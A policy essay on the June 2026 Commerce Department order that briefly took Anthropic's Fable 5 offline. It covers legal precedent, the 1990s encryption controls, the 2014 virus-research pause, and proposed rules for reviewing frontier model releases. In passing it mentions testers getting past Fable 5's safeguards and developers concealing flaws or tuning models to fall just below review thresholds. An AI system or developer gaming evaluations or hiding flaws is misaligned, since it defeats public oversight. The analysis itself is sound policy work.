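In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with a single letter, then lifted the order 18 days later, before any judge had ruled on it. No official has to treat that letter as a rule, but it could still become a precedent in five ways. Courts may read it as evidence that the government has the legal power to issue such orders, government offices may reuse the paperwork, companies may plan for similar orders, a later president may use the same approach, and other countries may copy it or try to escape its effects.

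### Practice that Congress tolerates

In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. In a concurring opinion, Justice Felix Frankfurter described when a president's past conduct can count as evidence of lawful power. The practice must be "systematic" and "unbroken", Congress must have known of it for a long time, and no one can have questioned it before.

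Frankfurter compared two records of presidential action. Presidents had temporarily closed public land to private claims 252 times over 80 years, and the Court had accepted that practice in 1915. But the government had only three comparable cases of seizing factories without a statute or a declared war, all from the second half of 1941. He found them inadequate in number, scope, duration and the legal justification that officials gave at the time.

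The argument from practice succeeded in the Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages, President Carter had agreed to move Americans' legal claims against Iran to an international tribunal, and President Reagan then suspended the lawsuits in US courts. The suspension was opposed by a company that said an Iranian agency owed it about $3.4 million. The Court found no statute that directly authorised the suspension, but it inferred that Congress had consented, partly because presidents had made at least ten such binding settlements since 1952. Congress had also passed a law in 1949 setting up a commission to distribute the money from such settlements, had amended that law for later ones, and had passed nothing against the Iranian one. The Court still warned that past practice doesn't create power by itself, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow.

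Something similar has already happened in export control law. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Congress appears to have ratified the Commerce Department's rule on deemed exports by going along with it, and the 2018 act now includes deemed exports in its definition of an export.

By these standards, the letter of 12 June is weak evidence. It is one case that lasted 18 days, and the department never publicly explained how the provisions it cited cover someone who types a question into a chatbot. Congress could not tolerate a practice it did not know about, and it could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Five senators demanded an explanation in August, which counts for less than a statute or a resolution would but makes it hard to say that nobody questioned the practice.

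The government also has a harder time defending a power it has never used before. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency law, and six justices agreed that if no president had ever found a power in a statute, the statute probably doesn't grant it. Commerce had reportedly never used its power to impose "interim controls" before June. If it sends a second letter, its lawyers will have only one earlier example to cite.

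They will not have a ruling against them either, since Legion dropped its lawsuit within days of the reversal, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too brief to litigate, but the plaintiff usually has to show that it could happen to them again. A government that lifts each order within weeks may therefore never face a ruling on its use of the power.

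### Letters and lists that officials can reuse

The first official to write an unusual letter has to find a legal basis and persuade colleagues and lawyers to accept it, but the next can start from the text of that letter. Just Security noted that private letters from the Commerce Department about chip sales have often come before broader public restrictions. The department can try a control on one company, see what goes wrong, and then write a rule for the rest.

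After June, officials could reuse two letters lifting controls, a list of more than 100 vetted organisations, and Anthropic's promise to work on protocols for future models. The 28 messages to developers about trusted partners show that officials continued part of this work for 12 weeks. By then, an improvised request had become almost routine.

Officials could base their demands on the terms they accepted last time, even though the next developer doesn't know what those terms were. The Atlantic Council observed that Anthropic's terms give other companies no clear guidance because Commerce negotiated them privately.

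Routines can also disappear when the people who run them leave. In June Axios reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and Thomas Lind, the head of policy for the National Cyber Director, planned to leave. If the next review depends on someone remembering how the last one worked, a few resignations could undo much of the precedent.

### What companies come to expect

A precedent can change a company's conduct before any official cites it. Within a day of the June executive order's signing, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. The article argues that large developers may like this arrangement because they have better access to officials than smaller rivals do and can help write the rules. OpenAI's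 complaints about the GPT-5.6 preview suggest this benefit has limits, though a company can dislike a delay and still prefer private talks to a law.

Companies may also decide to tell the government less. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its safeguards shortly before launch and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that officials would respond to a report by taking the model offline for 18 days. Reporting then has an expected cost of 3.6 days of sales. If staying silent carries a one-in-ten chance that someone else exposes the flaw, reporting is the better financial choice only if exposure would cost more than 36 days of sales. These figures are invented, and a responsible company would also consider the danger to the public. But the example shows why a few harsh reactions can affect what companies report more than many official requests for openness.

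Leicht and Phillips-Robins call the result "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to learn and anything a developer successfully hides goes unregulated. The shutdown of Fable 5 also gave outside testers a reason to hesitate. Amazon reported a finding about a company it had invested in, and that company lost its best product a day later, so the next tester might tell only the developer.

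No public evidence shows that a developer has concealed a finding because of the June order, though successful concealment would leave none. Anthropic instead promised to share more, and OpenAI submitted its next major model for review.

### What the next administration inherits

In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Sixteen months later, as SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* notes, his administration was asking AI companies to hold back their products. A later president who wants to restrict a model can point out that even an administration opposed to regulation did so. Republicans who defended the June order will find it harder to object to a similar order from a Democratic president.

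A one-off intervention can also leave behind tools that later governments can use. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that the June order, while disclaiming any licensing requirement, builds the government benchmark that a workable mandatory system would need to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A future Congress that wanted licensing could attach legal consequences to a test that already exists.

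A new president can undo much of this, as Trump did when he revoked the executive order behind Biden's reporting requirement. But the power to send export control letters comes from a statute and from regulations that predate Trump's second term, so a successor would keep it unless they chose to give it up, which presidents seldom do.

### How other countries respond

A foreign government that sees Washington cut off a model can claim the same power over its own developers, or it can try to depend less on American ones. Few governments can claim that power in practice, because hardly any have a frontier developer, but more can try to reduce their dependence. Axios reported that "tech sovereignty" was a prominent theme at the G7 summit days after the shutdown, though leaders there also knew they could not ignore the best models and use only homegrown ones.

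The order also undercut one of Trump's own programmes. In July 2025 he created the American AI Exports Program, which offers allies packages of infrastructure, tools and models, with faster export licences for the companies selected. Dean Ball, a former AI policy official in the administration, told Axios that the government's willingness to bar all foreign use of the best American models showed that decision-makers no longer cared about the programme's strategy. That is an overstatement, since the controls ended within three weeks, but foreign buyers now have to consider that the government could impose them again.

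### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online. SAN reports that the rules required him to register as an arms dealer first. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

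That November President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. SAN credits the ruling with pushing the administration to act. Industry pressure probably mattered at least as much, because American companies had to sell weakened products abroad while foreign competitors sold strong ones. In 1999 an appeals court panel also ruled for Bernstein, but the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, regulators allowed companies to export consumer encryption of any strength after a single technical review. The case ended a few years later on procedural grounds.

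*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the government withdrew Bernstein's case before it reached the Supreme Court. SAN's account, in which new rules overtook a rehearing, fits the sequence better. Both agree that the case left no binding appellate ruling. Officials relaxed the rules and the legal question stayed open, much as happened when Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5.

The government reversed its most restrictive rules, but the Commerce Department still classifies encryption products and sets conditions for exporting some of them. Other countries copied part of the American approach in 1998, when the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, agreed to limits on mass-market encryption. Developers elsewhere avoided the American rules. OpenBSD's developers, for instance, worked from Canada and included cryptography that a US project could not have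 freely exported.

The changes companies made to comply with the old rules lasted longest. They had built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into their software, and much of it stayed there after the rules changed. In 2015, fifteen years after the restriction ended, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak encryption.

### The pause on risky virus research

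On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. Flu experiments on ferrets had worried some scientists since 2011, and in the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus.

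The White House announced the pause, named the viruses it covered, and said it would last until the government had a policy to replace it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let roughly half of the affected projects continue. An advisory board studied the risks and benefits, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework that December, and the NIH then lifted the pause. Under the framework, government experts reviewed certain proposals before the department decided whether to fund them.

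The ban on new funding ended after three years, but the idea that officials should review such experiments in advance survived. Administrative routine explains much of this, since the pause gave an existing advisory board a specific task and a reason to finish it. The government also had clear legal authority because it was deciding how to spend its own money. Privately funded laboratories could legally carry on, but Anthropic was legally required to comply with the Commerce Department.

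The pause later returned for political reasons. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous experiments of this kind and told officials to replace the policy. President Obama had used the same measure once, and Trump adopted it despite agreeing with him about very little.

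The 2014 pause turned into a review process because it came with an assignment and a condition for ending it. The Fable 5 order came with neither. The voluntary review that agencies designed that summer came from the executive order signed ten days before the Fable 5 order, and neither document provided for the controls to end when the review was ready.

### Prior restraint and the status of model weights

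A prior restraint is a rule that forbids speech in advance or requires permission for it, and American courts presume that most are unconstitutional. The government can justify a ban on publishing particular research only by a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. But Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow an approval system for releasing models if it had suitable procedures.

The Supreme Court set out such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short fixed time, go to court to enforce a ban, and carry the burden of justifying it. The 12 June letter had none of these protections. It set no end date, and it left Anthropic to apply for licences from the department that had just restricted it. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the controls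 a prior restraint or a licensing system for that reason.

These protections apply only if a model, or what it produces, counts as speech. Lawyers disagree most about the weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Clinton's 1996 order had applied similar reasoning to encryption software, controlling it because of what it could do rather than any information it contained. A later essay in Lawfare disagrees with Rozenshtein, arguing that language models have a clear claim to the First Amendment's strongest protection because they are models of expression.

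Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for a model's weights than for its answers, since people can read the answers but nobody can read billions of numbers as a message. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and designs safeguards. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is not really a message from one person to another. It accepts that some laws about models could still be unconstitutional.

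Which argument is more relevant depends on the kind of release. A licence for open-weight models would restrict distribution of the weights, so it would depend on the question that divides Rozenshtein and his critics. Fable 5's users received only the model's answers, so Barthold's argument is more relevant to them. The government would reply that its letter restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans. No court has had to choose between these arguments, partly because Legion's lawsuit, according to SAN, made no First Amendment claim.

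Even if weights are speech, courts may apply a more lenient test to a rule about what software does. A federal appeals court did so in 2001, when it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. Given this uncertainty, Vagle (2026) sensibly suggests in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts would require them. Protections such as a deadline and quick access to a judge would help developers in any case.

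### The need for a clear statute

Under the major questions doctrine, courts refuse to find a power of great economic and political importance in vague statutory language. The Supreme Court has used this reasoning to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. In the tariff case, three justices applied the doctrine and rejected an exception for emergency laws. Three others reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation, so the part of the opinion applying the doctrine did not have a majority.

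The doctrine might not defeat the Fable 5 order. The three justices who applied it relied heavily on Congress's control of taxes, and they accepted that Congress may want to give presidents flexibility on national security. The three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs. Lawyers for Commerce could also argue that the 2018 act explicitly mentions exports and emerging technologies, and that one letter to one company does not transform the economy.

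The government would have more trouble defending a general system in which every developer needed the department's permission to serve foreigners. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described even the single order as expanding export control law to cover the mere use of a model. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run an approval system. Each new letter repeating the order would give officials more past practice to cite, but it would also weaken their position by enlarging the power they were claiming without clear permission from Congress.

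The article on the "chokepoint state" predicted that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system with no plausible statutory basis. That is probably right about a permanent system, but it offers less reassurance that courts would block an order that cites a statute, takes effect in an evening and ends before the first hearing.

A judge can also look at the government's motive. District Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and she found no sign of a reasoned belief that Anthropic would sabotage its own model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later a divided appeals court in Washington decided the company's other case the opposite way, holding that national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply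 chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

Both rulings are legal precedents in the ordinary sense, unlike anything the Fable 5 order produced. They concern what the government buys, so they don't settle whether it can stop a company from selling a model to other customers. But a developer that believed an export control letter was retaliation could cite Lin's reasoning, and the government would cite the appeals court's.

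### Four signs of precedent in 2026

An action is becoming a precedent if officials repeat it, people cite it, companies rely on it happening again, and other authorities copy it. The 2026 interventions differ a good deal on these signs.

| Sign | Export controls on a model | Vetting of early users | Government testing before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | No second case has become public | Yes, from June until at least 17 September | Yes, for GPT-5.6 and Astra among others |
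| Cited | By critics and lawmakers, mostly as a warning | By officials, who can point to Order 14409 | By officials and developers |
| Relied on | Customers and developers know it could recur | Law firms advise companies to seek trusted-partner status | Anthropic has promised earlier access for future models |
| Copied | House bills would create a similar power with more safeguards | No clear foreign copy | No clear copy; Britain was already testing models |

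Government testing before launch has become the most settled of the three. It began with the agreements of 2024, continued after a change of president, and has the support of companies that object to other parts of the review. The June order made it a formal part of policy, so it doesn't depend on people remembering a crisis.

Vetting of early users is newer but has already happened several times. In April, the White House objected to wider access to Mythos. Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* relayed Neil Chilson's view that the objection did little harm in itself but set a worrying precedent, because informal decisions favour companies with good connections. Within two months, officials were approving OpenAI's customers one by one. This supported Chilson's worry about precedent, although nobody outside the process can tell whether officials have favoured anyone.

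The export controls look more like a threat that the government could act on again. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, asked who could say that the government would not do the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It apparently hasn't so far, though it could have sent a second letter privately, and a company that complied might not announce it. No official has publicly cited the Fable 5 order as authority for another restriction. If one did, that would be much stronger evidence of a precedent than critics' warnings.

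The House bills copy the June order in an unusual way. Their sponsors want the government to be able to stop a model, but by a different method, with written reasons and access to a court. If such a bill became law, the June order would have led to a lasting power, but the legal theory behind the order would have been abandoned.

### The case for leaving things unsettled

Some people would see advantages in a response that creates no firm rule. Officials knew very little about models like Mythos in the spring of 2026, and a law written in April might have made their worst guesses binding. The history of encryption supports this worry. For years, export rules generally allowed only 40-bit keys in consumer software sold abroad. In January 1997, a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The limit was public and predictable, as a good rule should be, but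 it made people's communications less secure.

An improvised measure is easier to drop than a formal rule. Commerce ended the controls on Fable 5 within three weeks, while the text of the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations even after the department disowned it. Uncertainty about what triggers a review may also make developers more careful, because a company that knows the exact threshold can train a model that falls just below it.

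Leaving the rules unwritten keeps options open for officials but not for developers, who have to choose launch dates, hire staff and sign contracts without knowing what will be allowed. Informal practices also become fixed without anyone deciding that they should, as the trusted-partner messages suggest. They may be harder to correct than a bad regulation, because outsiders can't see them and have nothing specific to challenge.

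The objection is most persuasive about tests and thresholds, which can be wrong within months, and much less so about procedure. Officials did not need to understand Mythos to know that a company should receive written reasons, that one office should have the final word, or that an emergency order should have an end date. The 2014 pause on virus research shows that a government can admit it doesn't yet know the right rule and still publish what it has stopped, why, and what would let the work resume.

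## What rules have been proposed for the next release, and how would they have worked in June 2026?

Most of the rules that researchers, companies and officials have proposed would probably have kept Fable 5 online in June 2026. Several require a finding of serious danger before the government restricts a model, and no public evidence would have supported one. The proposals differ much more over GPT-5.6, which was not yet on sale, because only some would allow a government to delay a release.

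Officials faced two decisions that month. On 11 June, two days after Fable 5's public launch, they learned that Amazon's researchers had got past some of its safeguards. Two weeks later they had to decide whether OpenAI could launch a model it had been showing them for about a month.

### Limits on an emergency order

Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, BIS, the export control office behind the June letter, could restrict a model only after CAISI made a written finding. The Commerce Department would publish in advance which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. To suspend a widely used product, officials would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive that finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire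 after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The proposal borrows these requirements from the laws on sanctions and foreign investment.

Under this plan, Treasury Secretary Bessent would have had to pass Amazon's finding to CAISI. The testers could have tried the same tasks on other models, as Anthropic did, probably within a day or two. Nobody had reported any harm, so the testers could hardly have found broad and ongoing harm, and BIS could not have sent its letter.

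The expiry date would have helped Anthropic less. An order issued on 12 June could have run until 12 July, almost two weeks longer than the actual controls. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day order would take up a quarter of it.

The word "ongoing" is a problem because a government that learned how criminals could use a model against hospitals would have to wait for an attack before acting. The proposal applies this strict requirement only to products already in wide use, where a mistaken shutdown does the most damage, but people often discover ways around safeguards after launch. A test of imminent harm, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would be safer and, judging by the public evidence, would still have protected Fable 5.

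The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary presidential power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. These checks would apply whatever law officials relied on, so officials could not avoid them by using an export control letter. In June the administration could still have acted in an evening, but it would have had to disclose the action, and Anthropic could have gone to court.

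That outline sets no standard of evidence, no time limit and no deadline for a judge to rule, so a 19-day shutdown might still have ended first. A congressional override would take even longer, because a president can normally veto a resolution that cancels his own action, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers.

The Center for American Progress would give the administration this power even though it accuses the administration of retaliating against its enemies and worries that officials could secretly demand control over what a model says as a condition of release. It argues that the administration already uses the power without any checks, and that another president might have had legitimate reasons to act against Mythos. That is a good argument for adding checks, but their value would depend on details that the outline leaves to Congress.

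Anthropic published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), on 10 June, two days before it received the letter. The framework gives lawmakers several options for blocking dangerous models. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

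The options for restraining the agency are unusually strict. It might have to sue to obtain any of these remedies, and it could do so only for one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

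If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Amazon's report would not have counted as an independent evaluation, because the framework bars evaluators with a financial interest in the developer. The outside testers who had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards had found no universal jailbreak. The agency could have gone to court only if Anthropic had skipped a required report. The framework also calls for equal treatment of models with equivalent capabilities. Officials who acted over Amazon's technique would therefore have had to explain why they had not acted against GPT-5.5, which Anthropic's tests showed could find the same flaws.

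The agency could be too restricted, however. It could not act on its own assessment of a risk, so the list would not include a danger that the NSA found and the evaluator missed, or a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to a model. Anthropic presents this limit as optional and hopes that a government body will eventually be able to do the evaluator's work, which would solve much of this problem.

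Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. The size thresholds partly address this concern by exempting small developers. But a rival that outgrew them would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

### Deadlines for a review before launch

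De Mooy proposes standards for judging the government's review and does not ask for a new power to block models. The review would have a maximum length, and the developer could release the model when time ran out. Officials would have to choose one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. They would have to give written reasons for their choice, tied to a published standard, and the developer could appeal to another government authority.

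The public would get annual figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the reviewers failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. Repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it.

The deadline would have mattered most for GPT-5.6. If it was counted from when OpenAI first showed officials the model, about 30 days had passed by 26 June. Officials could still have limited the release, but they would have had to give written reasons, and OpenAI could have appealed. Otherwise, OpenAI could have released the model publicly that day, 13 days earlier than it did.

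These standards would have helped less with Fable 5, whose review would have ended before its launch on 9 June. They require officials to name a legal authority for a restriction, which the June letter did. Anthropic would have gained more from De Mooy's requirement that officials explain their evidence and state what the company must do to end the restriction.

A serious drawback of a default to release is that a dangerous model could reach the public simply because the testers were slow. OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June, has the same problem. It would make testing by CAISI compulsory but would not let CAISI block a launch, and developers could go ahead if the tests were late. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same title, concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

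Khan also notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. Such definitions can take years. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Khan worries more that Congress might override state laws immediately while the tests and auditors meant to replace them take years to develop.

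De Mooy's version handles the deadline better than OpenAI's because officials could still restrict a model after the deadline if they named a law and gave reasons. The proposal would also stop officials from using delay to extract unrelated concessions. The deadline is realistic for existing tests, since CAISI and UK AISI published preliminary findings on Kimi K3 within a week.

### Approval before release

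White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared AI models to medicines in a single television remark. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, makes a fuller case, comparing frontier models to cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the United States vets before they reach the public. Under its proposal, CAISI or private verifiers licensed by the government would decide whether each model was safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. Decisions would have time limits and be reversible as far as possible.

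Some proposals are milder. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) suggested making federal contracts conditional on a completed evaluation and approval for release. Just Security proposed a power to pause a launch when a model crosses a threshold set in advance, and called California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage reasonable.

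Under Sexton's system, OpenAI would have waited for a decision on GPT-5.6, much as it did. But the decision would have come from CAISI or a licensed verifier, through a process meant to be as open as practical.

Approval would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. The government had tested and approved the model before its release, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in the Miami Herald. Amazon's finding was new evidence that came after the approval. Sexton wants oversight to continue after release, so the reviewers could have reopened the case. CAISI's researchers reportedly thought the launch safeguards were extremely strong, so they would probably have left the model online while Anthropic improved its filter. The memo does not specify how a developer could appeal.

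In May, Bailey raised the usual objection that AI models, unlike medicines, are not stable products. Sexton concedes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act while new AI models appear every few months, and that a White House with power over releases could misuse that power.

NYU Stern replies that hacking, at least, is fairly easy to test for, because a software flaw either exists or doesn't, and a model either exploits it or fails to. This makes binding review more practical for hacking than for biological weapons. But such tests would not have settled the argument in June, because officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards kept users from accessing the underlying hacking skill it shared with Mythos 5.

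### Auditing the company

Ball's proposals would mainly regulate developers rather than individual models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that chose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) then argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

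Ball combined these ideas in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, written shortly before he was due to join OpenAI. Under his proposal, the government would license private auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety framework and how it uses AI internally to build better AI. Certification could be compulsory, or it could bring legal protection or access to government contracts.

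He gives several reasons for auditing companies. Companies produce many models, and the computing power needed for a given skill keeps falling, so a threshold based on a model's size soon becomes outdated. Future models might also change daily as they learn, or differ between users. Some of the most important risks come from models that companies use only internally.

Under Ball's plan, an auditor already working inside Anthropic could have quickly told officials in June how the company had tested its filters, so they would have had less need to decide whether they trusted chief executive Dario Amodei. But nobody would have ruled on the release of either model. The plan also would not have changed export law, so Commerce Secretary Lutnick could still have sent his letter.

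Ball predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. The indefinite freeze he feared did not happen, as officials cleared Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within two weeks of his essay, before the August framework was ready. His complaint that nobody knew the requirements is still valid.

An auditor who checks a company against its own rules may not notice that the rules are weak. Ball accepts this criticism but answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that auditors would learn enough within a few years to improve on the developers' standards.

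Khan thinks a government body could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. Ball doubts that the government could pay the necessary specialists or buy computing power quickly enough. If the auditors are private, developers may look for lenient ones. Anthropic suggests several remedies, including pooling funding and randomly assigning highly rated evaluators. Random assignment seems especially useful because a developer could not reward a lenient auditor with repeat business.

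### Expertise first

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, want the government to act without waiting for Congress. They would start with voluntary reviews, expand CAISI and, for open-weight models, develop tests that assume users will remove the safeguards. They would also begin work on defences that take longer to put in place, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for new pathogens.

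*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), published in May, proposes that developers give CAISI their models for review two or three weeks before a general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber danger, it would tell the cyber defence agency, CISA. CISA's director could then draw on an existing emergency fund to help vulnerable organisations, provided a significant incident was likely to occur imminently.

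Most of this review took place in June anyway. The government previewed Fable 5 before its launch, and CAISI tested GPT-5.6. The plan would mainly have added quicker help for the hospitals, banks and local governments that criminals might attack. It would not have given officials a new power to stop either model, or developers a new right of appeal.

The argument for building expertise first also has a weakness. The government already had specialists in June, but the officials who shut down Fable 5 do not seem to have waited for them. A larger, more influential CAISI would be harder to ignore, and most of the other designs would also rely on its work. But expertise would protect a developer more reliably if the law required officials to use it, as it would under the Atlantic Council's plan.

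### Mostly refraining

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, a May article for the James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) argues that government checkpoints tend to expand in scope. China, for example, first required internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. According to Loesel, regulators later withheld approval from AI services until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. An American official might similarly start by asking for protection against cyberattacks and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would keep CAISI's voluntary tests without adding a power to block releases.

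If the government had followed this advice in June, Fable 5 would have stayed online while Anthropic repaired its filter, and OpenAI would have launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June. On the public evidence, that might have been the best outcome of any design, but this assumes Amazon's finding was minor. If the technique had given users access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities, only Anthropic could have withdrawn the model.

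NYU Stern similarly argues that a voluntary system can't bind a developer that doesn't want to take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that an unprepared government will overreach, which also counts against refraining.

A defender of restraint could fairly reply that the trouble in June came from a vague existing power, so Congress should narrow that power before it creates another. Restraint would then require a law too, because Loesel's voluntary tests would not have stopped the Commerce Department from using export controls.

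### Public thresholds and secret tests

If the government publishes the level of skill that triggers a restriction, attackers may learn what officials fear, and developers may aim just below that level. De Mooy explains that a company could evade a computing threshold by keeping its main training run slightly under 10^26 operations, then adding dangerous skills through training that uses less computing power. More efficient methods also weaken the threshold over time, even if nobody tries to evade it.

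De Mooy would use a public threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, and would keep the detailed tests classified. The Atlantic Council similarly separates secret technical details from the criteria for restricting a company. For example, the government could announce that it will review any model that can take over a simulated company network without human help, but keep the network's design secret. A developer would know what skill to look for without being able to train its model to fail the test.

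Some criteria for safeguards could be entirely public, such as the severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic and its partners are drafting. Amazon's technique might still have received mixed scores on that scale. It seems to have added little to existing tools, but it might have scored high on ease of use, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Unless the scale also specified how to combine the scores, officials could have accepted every score and still disagreed with the company about what to do.

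### When sharing invites punishment

A developer that expects a shutdown whenever it reports a problem has a reason to look less hard for problems. The Atlantic Council sees this risk in its own plan, because disclosures to CAISI could lead to enforcement. It recommends review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

Compulsory testing helps because it leaves a candid developer no worse off than a secretive one. Anthropic's framework adds penalties for false statements and protection for employees who report concerns. Under a voluntary system, developers would need more reassurance. Ball and Frazier want CISA to handle information about models as carefully as it handles software flaws reported by private researchers.

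In June, however, the report came from Amazon. Testers outside a company need somewhere to report findings, and the developer needs a chance to respond before officials act. Anthropic has since opened a programme through which researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, but officials could still act on a report before the company had fixed the problem. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that risk by allowing a short period for repairs unless the danger was too imminent. This might also make an investor like Amazon less afraid that reporting a problem would damage its own investment.

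### Models that nobody can recall

Expiry dates, appeals and shutdown orders have little effect on a model that people have already downloaded. The Center for American Progress would also apply its checks to restrictions on open-weight models, but these restrictions work best before a model is published and on companies subject to US law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* recommends safety cases, in which a developer sets out evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety cases could force a developer to justify publishing a model's weights. The organisation admits that safety cases could not stop dangerous skills from spreading through published research or distillation.

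Restrictions on closed American models may also make open ones more attractive. Lawfare reports that Z.ai promoted its open-weight GLM-5.2 after the Fable 5 order by promising access without borders, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". If officials used a recall power often, they could therefore push customers toward models that no government can recall.

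For these models, the proposals by Leicht and Phillips-Robins are the most useful, because testing an open-weight model quickly and repairing vulnerable systems would help whether or not the model's developer cooperated. The second part of Anthropic's framework covers similar defences, which Anthropic warns can take years to build.

### The designs compared, and where opposed camps agree

The table compares the designs on the five abilities that make a government ready for a new model.

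| Design | Learning of the model | Testing it | Deciding who may act | Acting lawfully and proportionately | Explaining, reviewing and undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Voluntary | CAISI leads | BIS, after a CAISI finding | Emergency orders only for broad, ongoing harm | Public criteria, appeal, notice to Congress, 30-day expiry |
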